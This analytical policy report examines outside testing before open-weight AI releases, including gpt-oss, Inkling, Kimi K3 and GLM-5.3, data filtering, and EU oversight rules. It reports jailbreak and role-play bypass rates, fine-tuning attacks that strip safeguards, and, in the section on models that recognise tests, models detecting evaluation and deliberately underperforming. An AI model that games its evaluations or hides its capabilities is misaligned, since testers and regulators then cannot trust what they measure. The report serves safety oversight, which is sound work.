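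The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. It added training data on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, replaced an out-of-date virology test, and reported more clearly when a model had failed a question by refusing rather than by getting the answer wrong. It also created a test from procedures scientists had used in their own laboratories. These were not available online, so the answers could not have been in the model's training data.

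The most revealing discussion was about ProtocolQA, an existing test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. METR noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. Whether a model counted as High therefore seemed to depend heavily on that test. One recommendation was to drop it because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measured something the other tests missed. Both o3 and the modified gpt-oss-120b also fell short of the experts on the new test, which gives OpenAI's conclusion some further support.

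METR also asked what result would count as High. OpenAI first answered that it considers test results, likely threats, safeguards and other evidence together. It later said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them. METR could help improve the measurement but could not check how close gpt-oss-120b had come to OpenAI's limit.

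OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight. OpenAI probably counted the request for clear criteria, which METR considers only partly met.

OpenAI had also limited what the reviewers could propose. Recommendations had to concern catastrophic risks, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had invited suggestions for reducing the risks as well as measuring them, but the final version left out risk reduction. METR still suggested one way to reduce the risks, as a low priority, and OpenAI did not adopt it. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

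METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, which appeared 11 weeks after the release. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the early draft and the published study, because the company considers drafts confidential. An outside reviewer who spots an important change between drafts may therefore be unable to disclose it.

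None of this appears to have changed the weights. OpenAI also released the models with at least one weakness that it had measured itself. In a test where users try to get a model to disobey its operator's instructions, gpt-oss-120b kept following them 78% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 64%, compared with 92% for o4-mini. OpenAI published the figures, wrote that it needed more research to understand them, and noted that developers could fine-tune the models to resist jailbreaks better.

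OpenAI postponed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing, according to Özcan and colleagues, but nothing public connects the delay to an outsider's finding. They also write that OpenAI made its decision without external oversight, which is right about the decision itself but understates the reviewers' work on the tests. The reviewers had no power to stop the release, but they strengthened the evidence for it, since OpenAI says the test results contributed to its decision to publish.

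### Four outside testers for Inkling

In July 2026, Thinking Machines, an AI company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published its first open-weight model, Inkling, which accepts text, images and audio. The company let four organisations test the model itself before release, and they covered a much wider range of problems than the gpt-oss reviewers had.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how they divided the work:

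- Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, looked for general misuse that broke the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI, which supplies experts to AI developers, tested how Inkling treats vulnerable users, in conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
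- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that Inkling could tell when it was being tested.

Thinking Machines also ran its own tests, including a study that fine-tuned the model to bring out its worst-case capabilities. It credits OpenAI with the framework for this kind of work. According to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the company also used versions with suppressed refusals to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards.

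The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It found Inkling well below the most advanced models on loss of control, which was Apollo's area. It also reported that Inkling sometimes complied with requests about harmful topics when the user presented them as role-play or asked indirectly.

The model card does not separate the outsiders' results from the company's own, so readers can't tell whether Handshake AI found anything worrying in the conversations about self-harm, or how hard FAR.AI tried to get help with a weapon. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows new models closely, writes in his post *Inkling* that the card is much shorter than he has come to expect from American AI companies.

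Thinking Machines chose its four testers and the areas they would test, and two of them earn money from AI developers. That doesn't mean they tested Inkling leniently, but outsiders can't tell from the developer's short summary whether the results are reassuring or the tests were superficial. Publishing each tester's methods and results, with dangerous details removed, would help more than adding a fifth tester.

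It is also unclear what the testing changed. Thinking Machines writes that it "applied mitigations to reduce risks before release", without describing them in the model card or saying which findings led to them. The role-play flaw was still there when Thinking Machines published the weights. The company recommended that developers add a filter such as Llama Guard, but they can choose not to.

When Inkling came out on 15 July, Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, until it had tested them. The company released them on 30 July. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) describes the same role-play flaw in the same words. The smaller model did slightly worse than Inkling on a standard set of adversarial prompts (72% against 78%). Testing delayed the release of Inkling-Small,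 but there is no public sign that it changed the weights.

Like OpenAI, Thinking Machines relied mainly on marginal risk. It considers a finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and says it also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harm easier. But its final conclusion was a comparison with other open-weight models. One of those models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, was among the open models that generated data for the last phase of Inkling's training, according to Axios. An open release can therefore raise the baseline for later comparisons both through its own capabilities and through those of models that other companies train on its output.

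### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research's part of the work is especially vulnerable to evaluation gaming. In May 2026 Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had assessed. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that test recognition increasingly undermines tests that rely only on prompts and answers, particularly tests for deception. It proposes letting testers examine the model's internal workings.

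Developers of open-weight models have less reason than others to refuse to give outside testers the weights, because they plan to publish them anyway. A tester who can only send prompts before release has weaker tools than any member of the public will have afterwards. Sharing the weights early does risk a leak. If the developer intends to publish in two weeks, a leak would mostly mean that the model comes out two weeks early, without the chance to fix it or call off the release. Giving the weights to a few trusted testers would probably be worth that risk.

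Worst-case fine-tuning offers some protection against a model that deliberately underperforms, because rewarding the model for succeeding at the dangerous tasks should make its abilities harder to hide. But it doesn't help testers find out whether the model would sabotage its user's work when there is no sign of monitoring, because further training might change that behaviour.

### What a developer can do with an early finding

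A developer that learns of a flaw before release has options it loses afterwards. It can retrain the model, remove dangerous material from the training data and start again, postpone publication, offer the model only as a hosted service, or cancel it.

Retraining is the obvious choice for flaws that hurt well-meaning users. If testers find that a model is easy to hijack through email, the developer can train it to resist before anyone downloads it, and every unmodified copy will have the improvement. If they find that the model gives useful help with weapons, training it to refuse more firmly will achieve much less.

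Postponing a release, cancelling it, or hosting the model instead doesn't depend on how well the weights withstand modification, because attackers don't have the weights. A delay works only while it lasts, but it gives the developer time to make repairs and potential victims time to prepare, as might have happened in the two weeks when Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3. Hosting lets the developer add filters and ban users, but it prevents people from running the model themselves.

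The clearest cases of outsiders changing a system before release involve hosted models. FAR.AI tested GPT-5 for OpenAI and got past all the safeguards that operate while the model is in use. According to FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, OpenAI mitigated the problem before launch. UK AISI later took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* objected that the public still had no idea whether the safeguards were good enough.

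Repairing external safeguards would do little to make an open-weight model safer, so an open-weight developer who received FAR.AI's report would have to change the model itself or not publish it.

No developer seems to have announced that it cancelled an open-weight release, or offered a model only as a hosted service, because of what an outside tester found. Such decisions could easily stay secret, since a company has little reason to publicize a model it abandoned and its testers have usually agreed not to talk about their work. The lack of public examples is therefore only weak evidence that testing before release never stops a release.

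### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

Of the changes a developer can make to the weights, filtering the training data has the best evidence that its effect lasts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested it in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a joint project by the research group EleutherAI and UK AISI. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, one on the full data and the others on data without documents that the team's filter had linked to biological threats.

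The filter first checked each document against a list of suspicious terms and kept those with at most one, which were the majority. In the strictest version, the team discarded every document with two or more terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. In a less strict version, a small AI model reviewed some of these documents, and the team kept the ones it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the team saw no decline in the models' unrelated abilities.

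The team then tried to put the missing knowledge back by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, or fragments of words, from scientific papers related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best existing methods applied after the original training.

One of those methods, called circuit breaking, disrupts the way a model processes dangerous material. Before any tampering, it worked about as well as filtering, but fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it. The same fine-tuning did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous material.

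The experiment shows that filtering withstands an attack that would easily remove a model's refusals, but not that it would stop a rich and patient group. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, far less computing than OpenAI's imagined attacker could afford with $1 million or more. The models were also small, and the test questions covered harmless knowledge as a substitute for dangerous knowledge.

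The filtered models also did well on 1,000 questions about biological threats when the team supplied a passage containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the passages, as intended, but no combination of defences resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. Filtering protects best against people who don't already have the right documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the answer, a person could often find it without the model.

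OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. It filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved the amount of text it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved, to know more biology than gpt-oss, but the two models did about equally well. Casper and colleagues suggest that the effect of filtering may depend on how a developer does it, but say that companies publish too little about their filters for a precise comparison. One plausible reason for the weaker result is that gpt-oss could still learn from the remaining half of the data, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the whole subject.

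If a developer wanted to respond to a test of a finished model by filtering its training data, it would have to train the model again from the beginning. OpenAI says that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips. Repeating it would cost about $4 million, at an assumed price of $2 an hour. No company could plan, run and test a new training run within the 14 business days that OpenAI allowed for its reviewers' recommendations. Outside experts could do more if they examined the filter before the main training began, or tested a small model trained on the same filtered data. If they found that the filter had missed a category of dangerous documents at that stage, the developer would need only to change the filter and train another small model.

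## Does hosting a model before publishing its weights give outsiders enough time?

OpenAI had three outside reviewers for gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines had four outside testers for Inkling. A developer that wants thousands of people to look for flaws while it can still fix them can host the model first and publish the weights later. This is a form of staged release, in which the developer widens access step by step. If the flaws people find are serious enough, the developer can withhold the weights.

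In the summer of 2026, two Chinese companies hosted leading models before publishing the weights. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights after 11 days, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's after two weeks. Outsiders learned useful things about both models, but there is no public sign that their findings changed either set of weights.

### The precedent of GPT-2

OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 made staged release well known. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but published only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading or abusive text. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, outside research groups studied how people might misuse GPT-2 and how well software could recognise its output. When OpenAI published the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

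OpenAI did not host the full GPT-2 for the public during those months. Most outsiders could test only the smaller versions and had to guess how the largest would behave. Hosting avoids that problem because people can use the full model from the first day.

The delay also depended on nobody else publishing an equivalent model. In August 2019 two students released their own replica of the full GPT-2, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

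### Eleven days with Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026. It promised to release the weights on 27 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion weights, more than 20 times as many as gpt-oss-120b.

On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. The most serious result on this test is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models averaged 20.

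The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on the simulated corporate network that UK AISI had used to test GLM-5.2. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack the network.

For judging the marginal risk of publishing Kimi K3's weights, the comparison with GLM-5.2 matters more than the one with the best closed models. The institutes correctly stressed that Kimi K3 was well below the frontier. But the four models they listed as having completed the network attack before were all closed, so publishing Kimi K3's weights would let people attempt a complete attack of this kind, though not very reliably, without a provider who could block them.

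The institutes called the assessment preliminary. They ran only some of their hacking tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. A full assessment takes longer. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published the model's weights on 16 June.

Moonshot had four days between the joint assessment and its promised release date. It is unclear whether the company responded to the institutes or changed anything before release. It published the weights on 27 July as planned, and seven companies were already offering the model through OpenRouter that day (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

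Four days might be enough to add a filter to a hosted service or give a model a little more refusal training, but hardly enough to check that the training worked and had not made the model worse in other ways. To keep attackers from using Kimi K3's hacking ability, Moonshot would have had to postpone or cancel the release of the weights and add better safeguards to its own service.

The assessment still told companies what the model could do before anyone could download it. Governments can test a model quickly but then withhold the results, which makes the testing of little use to defenders. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do.

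### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay. If he is right, Moonshot had not publicly presented its 11-day delay as a safety measure.

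Ordinary customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's API and coding subscriptions from the start, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai limited the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users. The partners were to evaluate the model in controlled settings before Z.ai released the weights.

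By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was a much bigger step than Kimi K3. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, while the best American models in the same table scored 76.5% and 78%. Z.ai's figures for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 almost exactly match those of the British and American institutes, which makes its figure for GLM-5.3 more believable.

Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only the refusal training comes with a downloaded copy. Axios reported that Z.ai conceded it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

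The weights came out on 28 August. Neither the partners' findings nor any account of what Z.ai changed in response seems to be public. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives scores for coding, hacking and general ability, but no safety results. A company statement in the Chinese news report *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (IT之家, 2026) mentions two extra weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation but does not describe the results. The German technology site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

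On the day of the announcement, Z.ai published a register of security flaws in other people's software. By 18 August it listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects. More than half came from a single firm, Clouditera Security, and most of the rest from teams that include laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The register shows that researchers were using Z.ai's models for defence, but not whether anyone had tested how easily a criminal could misuse GLM-5.3.

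*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the published model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so other testers should repeat the comparison. But the results give no reason to think that two weeks of hardening made the model hard to misuse.

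The hardening may still have helped, since an attacker who has to use a simple trick is slightly worse off than one who only has to ask. GLM-5.2 had refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But the two groups used different tests, so their results cannot show how much Z.ai improved the refusals. A before-and-after comparison from Z.ai or one of its partners could show this.

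### Could anyone have stopped either release?

Z.ai held its weights back longer than Moonshot did, but the public learned less about its model before the weights came out. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, almost three weeks after the release. The reason is unclear. The institutes may have found it easier to test Kimi K3 through Moonshot's service, or they may have had other work in August.

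A developer can give its chosen partners better access than ordinary customers get, including to functions the public cannot use, but it can also choose partners that will not embarrass it. UK AISI and CAISI had no such relationship with Moonshot to protect, and they published a finding that reflected badly on its safeguards while the company could still act on it. The best arrangement would give full access to testers who decide for themselves what to publish.

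None of these testers appears to have had any power to delay publication. Both companies announced their timetables on launch day and kept to them. Others could object, as OpenAI's president Greg Brockman did on 17 August, when he linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai published the weights 11 days later. OpenAI sells competing models, which gave Z.ai an easy reason to discount the warning.

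A fixed release date is convenient for customers, but it means the weights come out whatever testers find during the hosted period. A developer could instead promise to release the weights once independent testers had repeated their tests on the final version and the results had stayed below a stated limit. It could still set a target date, as long as it would postpone the release after a bad result. A government could also impose such a condition. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Beijing is moving towards security reviews for frontier open-weight models.

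Such a process would take longer than Moonshot or Z.ai allowed, since neither gave anyone even the three weeks that CAISI needed for a full assessment of GLM-5.2. If testers needed that long, the developer took two weeks to retrain the model, and the testers spent another week checking the result, the whole process would last six weeks. The two weeks for retraining are a guess, and a serious flaw could take much longer to fix.

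Z.ai also hosted a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, before publishing its weights. The model appeared on OpenRouter and other platforms as Ox Alpha, and Z.ai did not confirm that the model was its own until the week of the release. Many people tried it, which is useful for finding everyday failures. But a tester who found a serious problem would not have known which developer to tell, or that the report was urgent because the weights would soon be public.

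### What testers miss when they have only the hosted model

Testing a hosted model cannot show what people will later make from its weights. Z.ai, for example, made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the later training. That training more than doubled the ExploitBench score within about two months of GLM-5.2's release. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 attack-building tasks, the number solved within two hours rose from 29 to 105.

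Even if testers had sent GLM-5.2 every possible prompt in June, they would have seen only the lower level of ability. Few attackers have Z.ai's staff, its computing power, or the large number of practice environments it built for the purpose, but a rival company or a government could do similar work on published weights. Estimating that risk in advance requires fine-tuning the model for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Outsiders can do this on a hosted model only if the developer lets them, and the GLM-5.3 model card reports no such test by Z.ai.

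Testers may also mistake the provider's safeguards for the model's. In a later audit of Kimi K3, Anzen Research warns that some of the audit's results on refusals and knowledge partly measure the provider's behaviour. The developer could avoid this during a hosted period by giving testers a version without filters. Kimi K3's safeguards were too weak to stop UK AISI and CAISI from seeing its hacking ability.

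Testing through somebody else's service has another drawback for government agencies, because the provider can record every question and could train its next model on a private test. An agency might therefore hold back its best tests until it can run the weights on its own servers, when its findings would come too late to change the published weights. UK AISI and CAISI did not explain how Moonshot's hosting had limited their tests, so it is unclear whether this was the problem with Kimi K3.

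The hosted version can also change during the test. If Z.ai retrained GLM-5.3 in the second week, the first week's results applied to a version that nobody could download on 28 August. Fixing flaws found in testing is a good reason to retrain, but somebody then has to test the final weights, because the fix could introduce a new flaw that becomes permanent once the weights are published.

Early testers tend to look where the developer or the news directs them, which for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 was mainly at hacking. Anzen Research notes that Kimi K3 came with an assessment of its capabilities but no "intent-side audit", a check for things like deception and manipulation. Apollo Research did not find GLM-5.3 reasoning about its own training until October, weeks after the weights were published.

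### What a delay costs, and whom it helps

During a hosted period, defenders can use the model only through its developer. As noze notes, that rules out companies whose code must not leave their own systems. The provider's filters can also block defenders' work. According to Axios, safeguards on American frontier models hindered Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in that summer, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. A two-week wait for a better model would be a minor inconvenience to most security teams, especially with the previous version still available, but a six-month wait would be harder to justify to them.

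Those two weeks also gave defenders very little time to prepare. Of the 2,436 flaws in Z.ai's register, 2,383 were still under embargo on 18 August, ten days before the weights came out. Some projects may have finished their repairs before the release, but embargoes commonly last 90 days. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 could have used it to search the same code for any remaining flaws.

Anthropic took longer with Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model that it first offered only to selected defenders. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues, who describe this as a head start before attackers had similar models. Defenders had more than four months between Mythos Preview's appearance in April and the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August. Most of that time came from Anthropic's decision to restrict its own model, and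 Z.ai's delay added two weeks.

A delay keeps a capability from attackers only if they cannot get it elsewhere. In Z.ai's comparison, no other open-weight model came close to GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, so the delay did keep that capability from people who wanted their own copy. It would have helped less if a rival had been about to publish an equally capable model. Hosting a model without effective safeguards also loses part of the benefit, because criminals can use the hosted version. Moonshot could have watched for them and closed their accounts, but Kimi K3 would help with attacks from the day it went online.

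It is harder to estimate how much a delay in publishing weights would hurt the developer. Moonshot has fewer resources than its largest American rivals and limited access to chips. Scientific American reports the argument that publishing weights helps such a company gain influence when it lacks the hardware to serve every user itself. A long hosted period would postpone that benefit. Z.ai's shares fell 3.6% on the day it announced GLM-5.3, but this is weak evidence of the harm from a delay because investors had other worries, including the company's losses.

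Hosting a model before releasing its weights can also make money. For 11 days Moonshot was the only provider of Kimi K3, so it could charge for access without competition from other hosts. Even after it released the weights, most of the seven providers on OpenRouter charged the same price as Moonshot. A short delay may therefore be good enough for business that the practice could spread without a safety argument. But commercial reasons alone will not persuade a developer to extend the delay when testers find a serious problem.

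Once a model's weights are published, copies spread quickly. KIberblick reports that compressed versions of GLM-5.3 were available on release day. The smallest took up 217GB, too much for an ordinary computer. The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 lists 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned derivatives, and shows about 410,000 downloads of the original in a month.

Both companies kept some control over large hosting firms through their licences. Moonshot requires a separate agreement with any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months. Z.ai sets the threshold at $10 billion, but requires companies above it to pass a security review whose scope and method Z.ai decides. A developer could use such terms to help get a later fix to many customers at once. They do not restrain hosts below the threshold or criminals who ignore licences.

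### Whether other developers are following

Thinking Machines also held back Inkling-Small's weights for about two weeks that July, but Inkling-Small, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 together do not establish a trend. It is unclear whether any developer of a leading open-weight model has repeated the practice since September or deliberately stopped it.

Moonshot may have become more cautious. On 29 October, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* ran an item headlined "Kimi curbs cyber offense". Restrictions on Moonshot's own service, or on a later model, would not affect the copies of Kimi K3 that people had been downloading for three months. If the company had made the same change between 23 and 27 July, it could at least have put stronger refusals into the weights before anyone had a copy.

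## Who requires outside tests before weights are released?

Moonshot and Z.ai decided for themselves how long to host their models before releasing the weights and which outsiders to give special access. The European Union leaves developers of the most powerful models less choice, because its law requires testing and its code of practice calls for outsiders to do some of it. The US government has set up a voluntary review of new models but excluded open-weight ones.

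### What the EU asks for

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, attack it to find weaknesses, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other duties unless they carry systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission says developers outside the EU have the same duties when they offer a model there, even free of charge.

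The experts who drafted the detailed safety rules assumed that 5 to 15 companies would be covered, according to their statement on a Future of Life Institute website. gpt-oss-120b may have used too little computation in training to be covered. OpenAI reported 2.1 million hours of training on H100 chips, each of which performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Even at full speed throughout, the chips would have performed about 7.5 × 10^24 operations, three-quarters of the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but until it does, the developer has none of these duties.

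The requirement for outside testing comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a developer that signs must have qualified independent evaluators test the model before it goes on the market, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators should get enough time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks. That is about four weeks, longer than either Moonshot or Z.ai hosted its model before publishing the weights.

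The Code also addresses the main weakness of a refusal score. Testers must try to draw out as much from the model as a likely attacker could. If the developer is relying on the model's safeguards, testers must also check whether those safeguards survive fine-tuning. Where appropriate, they should have access to the model's internal calculations and to the version with the fewest safeguards. An open-weight developer that let outsiders send only prompts would probably not comply.

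A developer can do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when it searches early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second is when the model is no riskier than an earlier one that has been through the full process or predates the Code. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant tests, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. This exemption would suit a cheaper version of an existing model, but probably not GLM-5.3, which was much better at hacking than its predecessor.

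The Code lists withholding a model's weights at first as an example of a safety measure. After release, developers must give independent evaluators free access to the model, and publishing the weights is one way to do so. The Code also suggests bug bounties as one way to monitor a model after release.

Its timetable suits hosted models better than open-weight ones. A developer must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office can still ask for changes to a hosted model when it reads the report, but thousands of people may have copies of an open-weight model before any official has seen what the outside evaluators found. A deadline several weeks before release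 would solve this, though developers would object to the wait.

Many of the most important open-weight developers have not signed the EU's code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Google, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories, but not Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. Signing is voluntary. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, but they can try to show by other means that their testing is good enough, and the Act does not explicitly require outside testers.

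### Whether a recall would work

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict the availability of a model already on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office can first hold talks with the provider, and the Commission can make any resulting commitments binding. A provider that refuses a request can be fined. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum at 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

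These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office first used them to request information from developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August and says that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) dates them to 1 September and says they went to more than 30 companies. Mätzler is probably right about the date, since he is a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. That gives DeepSeek another year for R1-0528, if the Act's duties apply to it, but OpenAI gets no extension for gpt-oss, which it released three days after the cutoff.

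When asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. It does not seem to have ordered a recall of any model so far.

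A recall of a hosted model could work within hours. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order's effect went much further than its wording required because one company controlled every copy.

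If the Commission asked Z.ai to recall GLM-5.3, Z.ai could close its own service to Europeans, delete the weights from its Hugging Face page, and ask the large hosting companies it has agreements with to stop offering the model. But it could not retrieve a copy from a server in Lyon, and Article 93 applies to the model's provider, not the server's owner. Microsoft could not retrieve copies of WizardLM-2 either, even though it wanted to withdraw the model.

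The Commission could act against some derivatives separately. Tse and colleagues point out that under EU rules, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the changes significantly affect its capabilities, generality or systemic risk. That might cover a company that retrains GLM-5.3 for hacking and sells the result. The rule would be much harder to enforce against someone who posts a stripped copy under a false name.

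A recall would still have some effect, because law-abiding companies would stop using the model and its developer would lose European business. That threat could make a developer more careful before the next release. But the people most likely to obey a recall are also the most likely to have installed a filter. The Commission would do better to restrict an open-weight model before publication, while the developer still has the only copy. According to Stan, the Commission can evaluate models before release. Under a passage of the Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, it can also have outside experts test them on its behalf. To use these powers in time, it would have to know that a release was coming.

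### What developers and governments promise voluntarily

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework for deciding when to release weights, which sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights because the risk would be broadly acceptable even if someone removed the safeguards. In the yellow zone, it should release the model in stages, limit access to approved users, or host the model while it decides whether to release the weights. In the red zone, it should suspend or postpone the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can only ask platforms, hosting companies and other users for help.

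Tse and colleagues set a stricter standard for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A capability that is tolerable behind a provider's filters can be too dangerous in a model anyone can modify. They want developers to consider who might misuse the model, where people will run it, what it could do after further training, and how well society could cope. These judgements have no common scale, so two developers could put the same model in different zones without either violating the framework.

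They call for audits with full access to the weights and the model's internal workings, and treat fine-tuning the model for harm as a necessary test. That is more than Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3, whose delayed release they cite as good practice. The framework came out after that release, so Z.ai's next major model will be a better test of the company's commitment.

Tse and colleagues recommend a third-party audit only for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones. They recommend standardised tests and shared guidance for models that equal the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so by this rule even GLM-5.2 would have needed no outside audit for its hacking ability. But a model can be dangerous without being the best, as Tse and colleagues recognise in the same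 framework by lowering the threshold for open weights.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published on 14 September 2026 by the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, also addresses open models. According to Tse and colleagues, who call the document version 2.0 in one place but cite version 3.0, it recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on rules, tell users about a model's risks and their own security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. Their summary contains no requirement for outside testing before release. Telling users about risks could help well-meaning companies, but a list of prohibited uses will not stop someone who has already decided to ignore it. Cheung and Wang report that Beijing is moving towards security reviews, so stricter rules may follow.

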